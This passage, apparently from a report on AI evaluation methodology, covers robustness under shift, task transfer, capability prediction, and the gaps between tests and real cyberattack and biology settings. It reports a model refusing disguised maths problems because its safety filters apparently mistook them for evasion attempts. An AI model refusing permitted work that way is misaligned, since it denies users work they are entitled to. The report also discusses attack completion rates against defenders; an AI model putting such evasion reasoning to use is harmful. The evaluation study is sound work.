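| HANS | Built to defeat three simple shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Written by people trying to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | Depends on what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
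| PAWS | Pairs made by scrambling words | 49.7% | 69.6% |

An evaluator who tested OPT only on MNLI would have called it robust, but on PAWS it did no better than guessing. The choice of dataset would also have decided which model looked better, since OPT was 16 points ahead of OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points behind it on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues then measured each model repeatedly during training. At each point, they predicted its accuracy on every shifted collection from its accuracy on the familiar one, and recorded how far its actual accuracy was above or below the prediction. A model that did better than predicted on one collection sometimes did better than predicted on the others and sometimes did worse. If robustness were a single property, it should have done better than predicted on all of them. For the same two collections, the differences from prediction could be positively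 correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. Larger models showed no clearer pattern than smaller ones.

Boglioni and colleagues studied small, old models on only one kind of task, and their checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. Several of OPT's scores are so close to 50% that much of their change during training must be noise, which would hide a real correlation. The study is good evidence that results from a single shifted test can be misleading, but weak evidence about how current models behave.

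This result is compatible with the findings on image classifiers. Miller and colleagues compared different models without controlling for general ability, while Boglioni and colleagues followed one model at a time and controlled for accuracy on familiar items. A model with a higher score on the original test can therefore reasonably be expected to do better after a shift. But a model that has passed one robustness test may still fail the next, so evaluators should test the shifts that are likely in use.

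### Rewording familiar problems

The mildest shifts change only how a problem is presented. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 items from each of six datasets under 24 conditions, with changes such as paraphrases, different worked examples and stray characters. They counted a model as robust on an item only if it gave the same answer under all 24 conditions.

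When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, their accuracy was 95% to 97%, and they were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had fallen at random across the conditions, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%. So the errors were concentrated on a few difficult reviews, and most reviews were easy in any wording. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

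Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes with mastery of a task and may need less separate study. Their evidence supports this only for light changes, and they tested no closed models. In one exception, two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy on a reading test, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that accuracy and consistency rose together in larger models, with a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation was −0.51 in models with up to 15 billion parameters. The negative correlation may be because a weak model can give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

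Heavier changes produce larger differences between models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words, mixing in the text of a second problem or writing the text in a grid. The prompt explained how to undo every disguise except one, which was self-explanatory. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round them.

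A disguised problem may not be the same task, since the model has to decode the text before it can solve anything. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the disguised text snaked back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the 34-point gap comes from the difficulty of reading the grid.

An average over many kinds of rewording can hide one kind that makes the model fail. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) therefore takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and looks at the largest drop across seven kinds of change. It labels the model's success on a problem "robust" if that drop is at most 10 percentage points and "spurious" if it is at least 25. But chance can easily inflate the largest of seven measurements. Suppose a model solves every version 95% of the time and gets eight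 attempts at each kind of change. About a third of the time, it will fail two or more of the eight attempts for at least one kind and be labelled "spurious" by chance.

*Capture the Flags*, by Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), is the most relevant study for a security evaluator. They took 16 capture-the-flag exercises that leading models could already solve and rewrote the program code in each to make 23 further versions. The weakness and the way to exploit it stayed the same. They then ran 13 model configurations, all based on models from 2025, five times on every version.

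| Version of the code | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All names replaced | 97.3% |
| Several kinds of useless code and comments added | 64.0% |
| Names replaced, useless code and comments added | 55.7% |
| Scrambled by an obfuscation program | 22.9% to 28.8% |

The result for replaced names is reassuring about contamination, because a model that had only memorised the published code should have struggled without the familiar names. The figures for scrambled code, however, overstate the models' ability. Three of the 16 exercises required little more than running the supplied program, which doesn't depend on the code being readable. If we assume that the models always solved those three, they solved only about 5% to 12% of the others. An evaluator whose real targets all required reading the code would have to give the three easy exercises a weight of zero.

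These failures also depended heavily on how many tokens each run was allowed. The added code and comments nearly doubled the number of tool commands the models used, and 97.9% of all failures occurred because the run reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. Very few runs ended with wrong answers. Honarvar and colleagues did not test how many of the failed runs would have succeeded with a higher limit. The limit in AISI's network simulations was 500 times as high.

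## Transfer to tasks that were not tested

Reweighting and rewording only help with types of exercise that the evaluator has already tried, because untested types have no results to adjust. For untested types, the evaluator can ask whether models that have learned some tasks can usually do others, which is a question about training. They can also ask how much they can infer about untested tasks from results on tested ones, which is a question about evidence.

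### Holding out whole tasks

The most direct test of transfer is to train a model on some tasks and test it on others. In 2021, Google researchers took about 60 language datasets, rewrote the items as instructions and sorted the datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. To test their model, FLAN, on one cluster, they trained it only on the others. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. Training on more clusters improved FLAN's results on new ones, but training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on new clusters.

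In the same year, another team trained a model called T0 with four types of task held out. In 2022, a collection called Super-NaturalInstructions extended the method to more than 1,600 tasks.

The researchers excluded the test tasks from instruction training, but the models had already been trained on huge amounts of web text, which contains translations, quizzes and reviews. The models may therefore have already seen examples of the tasks. Outside evaluators can't repeat the design with a current model, because only its developer can keep a task out of the training data. Researchers who want full control over the training data train small models from scratch on artificial tasks.

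### From a list of tasks to a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many tasks a model has to practise before it can solve new ones. Each of their tasks is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consists of eight random inputs, x, and an answer:

y = w · x + noise,

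where w · x means multiplying each input by the matching number in w and adding up the products. The model sees a series of 16 examples that share the same w, and has to predict each answer from the examples before it. It can only do this well if it works out w along the way.

Raventós and colleagues trained the model on a fixed collection of M tasks, each with many different examples, and compared its predictions with those of two mathematical methods. The first averages the M training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. No method can do better on the training tasks, but this one can handle a new task only by blending old ones. The second is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to noisy data, which does not use the collection and gives the best possible predictions when w can be anything.

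With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the blending method, so it did well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks tied the model more closely to them until the number of tasks reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, above which the extra examples improved its performance on new tasks. Above the threshold, the model had learned a general method, even though blending would have scored better in training.

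The threshold was lower for a smaller model, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because a smaller model has less capacity to memorise. It rose roughly in proportion to the length of w, from about 16,000 tasks when w contained eight numbers to about 65,000 when it contained 32. This is much slower than the growth in the volume of possible tasks, which is exponential in the length of w.

But these new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, removed this advantage by taking the training tasks from only part of the distribution. Each task was defined by a list of ten numbers, scaled to be a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. All training tasks lay within a certain angle of one fixed point, while test tasks could lie anywhere on the sphere, including almost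 directly opposite that point.

Models trained on tasks within an angle of less than about 120° solved new tasks from that region but did badly outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did equally well everywhere. When the answers contained noise, this change happened at about 135°.

This is less of a reach than it sounds, because the 120° training region already contains about 94% of the possible tasks in ten dimensions, where nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the region contains only 75% of the tasks. At 45°, the region contains less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere. Models trained on it did better on distant tasks than the optimal method for the training tasks, which never gives a w outside the region. They were still far from solving those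 distant tasks.

Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, varying the number of training tasks and the angle over which the tasks were spread. With too few tasks, the models memorised them and failed on any new task. With many tasks from a narrow region, they solved new tasks only from that region. They generalised to the whole sphere when the training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

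In all these experiments, the examples in the prompt determine the right answer, so Goddard and colleagues class the change from training to test as a special kind of covariate shift. By the same reasoning, a new instruction changes only a language model's inputs. The shift was mild in one respect, since every task was still a weighted sum. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which similar models failed, for instance when every test task was at right angles to the training tasks.

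Nobody knows how to apply these thresholds to a language model. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and measure their diversity. There is also no agreed angle between, for example, attacking a web server and attacking a router. The experiments show that a model can learn a general method from a finite list of tasks, but not whether a particular model has done so for computer security.

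### Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Reasoning in steps might help with new tasks, since a model could break an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with models they trained to manipulate short strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem in the main test requires two operations in a row, and the model writes out its working before the answer.

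They changed the task, the length and the format separately, so that each failure had a known cause.

- **Task.** Models solved every problem of the kinds they had trained on. When they had practised three of the four possible pairs of operations, they got the fourth pair completely right only 0.01% of the time. Their written steps were correct, but the final answers were wrong. When they had practised the two operations in one order and met them in the other, the answers were always right and the steps always wrong, because both orders give the same result and the models had written out the practised one. Further training in which only about 0.015% of the data came from an unpractised kind of problem was enough for these models to generalise to it quickly.
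- **Length.** Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five. They often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models that had practised only one number of steps also failed when a problem needed a different number.
- **Format.** Inserting a stray symbol into the question did more damage than deleting or replacing one. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations mattered more than changes to the surrounding words.

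Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage when it is pushed beyond training distributions". They also prove that a model's expected test error is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that errors must increase as the distributions move further apart. When the distributions have no overlap, the limit is higher than the largest possible error. The evidence for their conclusion therefore has to come from their experiments.

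Small models trained on two operations may be weak evidence about frontier models. Most of these models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the regression experiments suggest that a model trained on only one or three tasks should be expected to memorise, because it is far below any plausible diversity threshold. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures across sizes and argue that the gap between training and test data matters more than scale. But they made the models larger without making the training much broader, and broad training is what distinguishes frontier models.

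They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter problems and found similar trends. This partly answers the objection, because both models had already been trained on a wide range of text. However, intensive training on one narrow pattern can make a capable model repeat it, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the failures.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter puzzles lack the richness of natural language and that they couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models. If we read their results as a claim about all language models, they are hard to reconcile with recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, although developers may have prepared their models for similar games. The more useful finding for evaluators is that a model can write correct working and get the answer wrong, or reach the right answer with the wrong working, so checking only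 one of them is not safe.

### Counting families instead of exercises

Even if a model transfers some of its skill, the evaluator has to use the tested tasks to estimate how much. In the invented example, the evaluator ran 200 exercises from ten families, but to make a claim about untested families, they have to treat the ten families as the sample. Another 20 exercises on web applications would improve the estimate for web applications but reveal almost nothing about encryption.

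In outcome A, the model solved nothing in any of the ten families. Suppose someone had drawn these families at random from a large pool, and let p be the share of families in the pool where the model would solve at least one of 20 exercises. The chance of seeing no success in ten families is (1 − p)^10, and this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model would solve at least one of 20 exercises in no more than 26% of families. The same 200 failures gave an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate earlier, but that bound applied to new exercises from the same ten families. The upper bound on the average success rate across the whole pool is also 26%, because the model might solve every exercise in 26% of the families and none in the rest.

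Lowering the 26% bound requires testing more families. If the model failed in all of them, 29 families would bring the bound below 10%, and 59 would bring it below 5%. More exercises per family would not lower the bound, but they would make it harder to overlook a weak skill. A model that solves 5% of a family's exercises has only a 64% chance of solving at least one of 20.

In outcome B, the model solved everything in three families and nothing in the other seven. Its average is 30%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points if we treat the 200 exercises as independent and 15.3 points if we treat the ten families as the sample. An exact 95% interval for three successes out of ten is about 7% to 65%, so the test gives only a very rough estimate of the share of all families that the model has mastered.

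The general formula is the one that Miller used for repeated attempts at the same item, moved up one level. With F families and k exercises in each, the variance of the average score is

(B + S/k) / F,

where B measures how much the success rate varies between families and S how much results vary within a family. In outcome B, S is zero, so one exercise per family would have been as informative as 20. In a less extreme case, with the values from Miller's example (1/12 for B and 1/6 for S), the evaluator could divide 200 exercises in several ways:

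| Families | Exercises in each | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 |

Spreading the exercises thinly across families gives the best estimate of the average but little information about any single family. An evaluator who fears an intruder with one excellent technique needs that information and may reasonably accept a less precise average to get it.

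All these figures assume that evaluators drew the families at random, which they rarely do. Nobody has a complete list of the ways into a company network from which to draw ten. Evaluators usually choose families that experts think of and that are easy to simulate, and a model may do better or worse on the others. The figures also depend on where one family stops and the next begins. If the evaluator split web applications into four families, the ten would become thirteen, and the bound in outcome A would fall from 26% to 21% with no new exercises. Evaluators therefore have to fix the division before the test, using the same rule for the whole pool.

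### Predicting scores from a model's ability

When random sampling isn't possible, an evaluator can assume instead that results on different tasks have common causes. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, does this with an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item. In a common version,

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

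Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. When a is 1, the chance is 88% if ability is two units above difficulty and 12% if it is two units below.

This allows a further check on outcome B. If other models also find the three solved families the easiest, a single ability can explain the result, and the evaluator can expect the model to fail on harder families. If weaker models solve some of the other seven families, the model's skills are uneven, or it has memorised the exercises it solved.

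The research organisation Epoch AI applies almost the same formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It used 1,324 published scores to fit one capability number for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI says the index now uses 41 benchmarks. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score.

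One number per model fits the scores fairly well. It explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. But Ho and colleagues had fitted the formula to these same scores, so this isn't a test of prediction. They came closer to testing prediction with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people need for the task. They worked out the relation between capability and time horizon from about 60% of the models that METR had measured. When they checked it on the rest, it explained 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

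Other methods try to predict a model's scores on benchmarks it was not run on. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes these from methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a few of that benchmark's items. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the possible scores missing. Their program, BenchPress, describes each model and each benchmark by an average level and two other numbers. When they hid half of each model's known scores, half of BenchPress's predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score.

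Zeng and Papailiopoulos also simulated the release of 27 new models, training the program only on older models. When the program had one score from a new model, its typical error was 9.2 points. The error fell to 4.8 points with five scores and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because they count the scores they reveal as predictions with no error.

These errors are small enough to help a developer decide which tests to run. They are less reassuring for a safety evaluator, because a median error doesn't measure how large the biggest misses are. BenchPress also requires other models' scores on the benchmark in question, and the main dataset includes only benchmarks with at least eight such scores. It can predict how a new model would do on an established test, but not how any model would do on a task that nobody has tested. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also point out that a benchmark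 whose scores are easy to infer can still show where a model fails.

### Rating what a task demands

To predict performance on an entirely new task, an evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on other models' results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called ADeLe. A language model rates each item on 18 scales from 0 to "5+", following written rules with examples for each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about what somebody falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how easily one could guess the answer.

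Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on a set of scales and ran 15 models on the items. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so its ability profile doesn't depend on which other models they tested. For each model, they then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict from the ratings alone whether the model would solve an item.

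The predictor's accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The weighted average over the 15 models was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 when whole tasks were held out and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were. A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched this 0.84 on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on held-out tasks and much lower on held-out benchmarks.

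Microsoft's announcement of the *ADeLe* paper's publication in Nature reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This figure resembles the AUROC of 0.88 that the 2025 preprint reports for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but the AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.85. AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions, so comparing the two measures requires caution.

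Predictions for held-out benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult items and to gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. For example, if no training item needs both deep chemistry knowledge and long planning, the classifier has no data on how the two interact and has to extrapolate.

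*Beyond Scores* (2026) takes a similar approach within mathematics, estimating fine-grained abilities from one benchmark and using them to predict results on another. The average AUROC of these predictions over 41 models was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the pair of benchmarks. This is encouraging, but two sets of mathematics questions have far more in common than a written exam and a cyberattack.

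ADeLe is particularly attractive for evaluating dangerous capabilities because an evaluator could rate the demands of a harmful task without asking a model to carry it out. A model with level 3 knowledge, for example, would probably fail a task that required level 5. But the evidence so far comes almost entirely from written questions, and Zhou and colleagues note that their collection contains few tests of agents that act and adapt. None of the 18 scales measures whether a model can recover from a failed attack or guide a novice through hands-on laboratory work.

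### Uneven abilities

All these methods work better if models that do well on one task also do well on others, as they tend to. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. But many of the models in such comparisons were released years apart, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything. Correlations can therefore be high even if the benchmarks give different rankings for models released in the same month, which are the ones an evaluator usually has to compare.

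Estimates of how much a single ability explains also vary with the data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general component accounted for about half the variation in scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two components explained more than 90%, but they could measure this only on a block of 13 benchmarks and six models with no missing scores. The scores of six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions, so it is less surprising that two capture most of the variation.

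Epoch AI named the next component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored highest on it. Relative to their general level, these models tended to be better at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of the index, which predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, a test with images.

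Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component, "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. Under the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

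In a deep world, a high general score is reason to expect that a model will be good at any untested dangerous task, including those that no developer has worked on. In a contingent world, the score would overstate the model's skill at tasks its developer left out of training and understate its skill at tasks the developer concentrated on. A company that trains a model intensively to find software flaws could then make it much better at attacking software than its general score suggests.

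Epoch AI proposes testing this with an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark, but concedes that outsiders can't see a model's training data and so don't know what is unusual for it. The tests in obscure programming languages come fairly close to this, and Kimi K2.5 did far worse on them than one would have predicted from its Python results.

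## From the test environment to other environments

A task can stay the same while its environment changes. Copying a customer database from a company's server has the same goal and scoring rule whether or not anyone is watching the network. But a model that can copy the database when nobody is watching may lose its connection within minutes when somebody is.

Reweighting doesn't help with such a change, because a test without defenders contains no runs in which anyone resisted the attack. The evaluator needs results from both environments, or a good argument that the difference between them doesn't matter. Researchers have published a few such comparisons in computer security, programming and biology.

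### What can change around a task

Six features of the environment often differ between a test and real use.

| Feature | In a typical test | In real use | The test result is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | One scaffold, which the evaluator chose | Whatever the user can build or buy | Too low |
| Active defenders | None | Staff and software that react | Too high |
| Duration | A fixed limit on tokens or hours | Days or weeks | Too low if the limit stopped the model, too high if errors build up in longer work |
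| Goals | One stated goal and a clear sign of success | Vague goals and often no such sign | Too high |
| Human partners | None | A user who may correct the model or misunderstand it | Too low or too high |
| Physical work | None | Somebody has to carry out the advice by hand | Too high |

These errors don't reliably cancel out, and the features also affect one another. In an undefended sandbox, extra time helps the model because it can try more approaches. Against a security team, a longer attack also gives the defenders more chances to notice it. An evaluator who corrected for duration and defenders separately could get the wrong answer.

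*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) rated its longer software and research tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as an environment that changes on its own or irreversible mistakes. The average task had about 3 of these features and none had more than 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would have at least 9. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but their results improved over time at a similar rate on both. It is unknown whether this also holds for tasks with 12 or 15 of these features, because METR tested none.

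### Internal and external validity

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) requires evaluations of the most serious risks to be sound (internal validity), representative (external validity) and reproducible. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission, developers who voluntarily sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

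An evaluation has internal validity if its results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. It has external validity if it is calibrated well enough for its results to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

The chapter gives eleven examples of evidence for internal validity, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, keeping test data out of training, repeated runs under different conditions, and close inspection of what the model did. It gives only three for external validity: a description of the test environment, an account of how it differs from the real one, and diversity in the test environment. Neither list is exhaustive, and according to the chapter, the right evidence is likely to vary with the risk and the method.

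The first two examples for external validity concern disclosure. A developer could truthfully report that its simulated network had no defenders, but readers still wouldn't know whether the model could get past them. Testing on diverse networks gives better evidence, since a result that holds on ten very different networks is more likely to hold on an eleventh. But the ten networks are still only a sample, and they may all lack defenders.

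A separate, more demanding rule on elicitation requires evaluators to be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the malicious users they are worried about, and to match the scaffold and tools they expect to be used with it. This covers the first row of the table above but leaves defenders and physical work to the evaluator's judgement.

Whether a flaw affects internal or external validity depends on what the evaluator claims. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token limit that stops an agent early. If the benchmark is supposed to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, the limit distorts the measurement, which is a problem of internal validity. If it is supposed to measure one model with one scaffold and one token budget, the score is accurate but may not hold for an attacker with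 a larger budget, which is a problem of external validity.

### Single exercises and whole networks

In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% on isolated, expert-level exercises and completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In an isolated exercise, the model starts with the information that there is a flaw to find. On a network, it also has to work out which machines are worth attacking and keep track of the passwords and access it has already gained.

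If the model had one try at each of the 32 steps and succeeded 73% of the time, as in the exercises, it would finish only about one attack in 24,000. To finish 30% of attacks, it would need a success rate of about 96% at each step. Most steps were presumably easier than an expert-level exercise, and a model that fails at one step can try another way. The network result is also imprecise because it comes from only ten attempts.

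The simulated network had no defenders, and their presence could lower the completion rate. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and ending the attack at each step. An attack would then get through all 32 steps unnoticed 0.95^32, or 19%, of the time, and a completion rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to about 22%. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, because the test gave no information about the real chance of discovery. A model that knew about the defenders might also choose quieter methods, which would lower the chance of discovery but perhaps take longer.

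A larger budget helps the attacker. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that security agents' results improve roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they use, so each tenfold increase in tokens brings a similar improvement. A single completion rate therefore describes the model's performance at one budget and against one level of defence.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

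Software is a convenient place to compare automatic scoring with human judgement because programmers routinely review each other's work. METR had a particular reason to make this comparison. Agents were doing well on benchmarks in early 2025, but experienced programmers in one of its trials took 19% longer to finish work on their own projects when they could use AI tools.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluates agents of that period on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR first ran the tests that the original programmers had written for each change. It then picked one run per task at random, and a reviewer judged whether the project could accept the code without substantial further work. The reviewer looked for five kinds of fault: missing or incorrect core functions, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other weaknesses in the code (METR, 2025). The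 agents' code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed the review, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

A larger study followed in March 2026. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR asked four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests.

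This doesn't mean the models were half as capable as their scores suggested. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) points out that the models had one attempt at each pull request (a proposed change to a program), while human programmers usually revise theirs after a reviewer comments. METR also thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the remaining faults. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether people give the model feedback in real use.

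Automatic tests can also be too strict, which makes the score too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

METR changed the judge and kept the items, which makes a new task in Wu and colleagues' terms. A security evaluator should be careful about applying METR's result to attacks. Maintainers reject clumsy code because they will have to look after it for years, but an attacker has no maintainers to satisfy and can use badly formatted code as long as it breaks into the server. Some of the discount that a software company should apply to benchmark scores would therefore be a mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

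### Written biology tests and laboratory work

The gap between test results and practical use is widest in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Two studies published in February 2026 examined what novices could do with models of about that generation, one using problems that people could solve at a computer and the other in a physical laboratory.

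In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, worked on longer coding problems, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

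Novices were about three and a half times as accurate with models, scoring just over 17% compared with about 5% without them. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5%, while novices using models averaged 42.2%.

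Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the laboratory trial, which the organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

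| What people had to do | With the internet only | With models as well | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written virology questions (average score) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Written questions on human pathogens (average score) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long virology problem at a computer (average score) | 58.2% | 53.4% | not reported |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (share who succeeded) | 55.3% | 68.8% | not tested |
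| All three core laboratory tasks (share who succeeded) | 6.6% | 5.2% | not tested |

Only 5 of the 76 people with the internet and 4 of the 77 with models completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the data are consistent, at 95% confidence, with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. A calculation after the trial found that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, so both groups of participants did worse than expected.

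The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the stage in the model group than in the comparison group, and the people in the model group who grew cells did so sooner. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

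Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that poor planning contributed to the trial's result. Many readers had taken that result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach, and participants in both groups did name YouTube as their most useful resource. But one task included a planning step that people could do entirely at a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen suitable materials, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the hands-on part may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work than the others, in which case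 41% is too high a figure for novices in general.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A new trial could find a much larger effect if wrong advice was the main obstacle, but newer models would help less if the main obstacle was manual skill.

The users were probably part of the problem too. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to them, though heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells. Users with more practice might get more out of the same models. METR adds that other developers may take months to build useful tools on top of a new model, and a trial of the plain model wouldn't measure the effect of those tools. On the other hand, participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and obtaining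 either would be an obstacle outside the trial.

The long virology problem in the table suggests that "written tests" should not be treated as one kind of environment. The models gave participants no advantage on this problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which the models might otherwise have helped them find. This explanation is uncertain because part of the instructions was accidentally missing and some models refused to answer.

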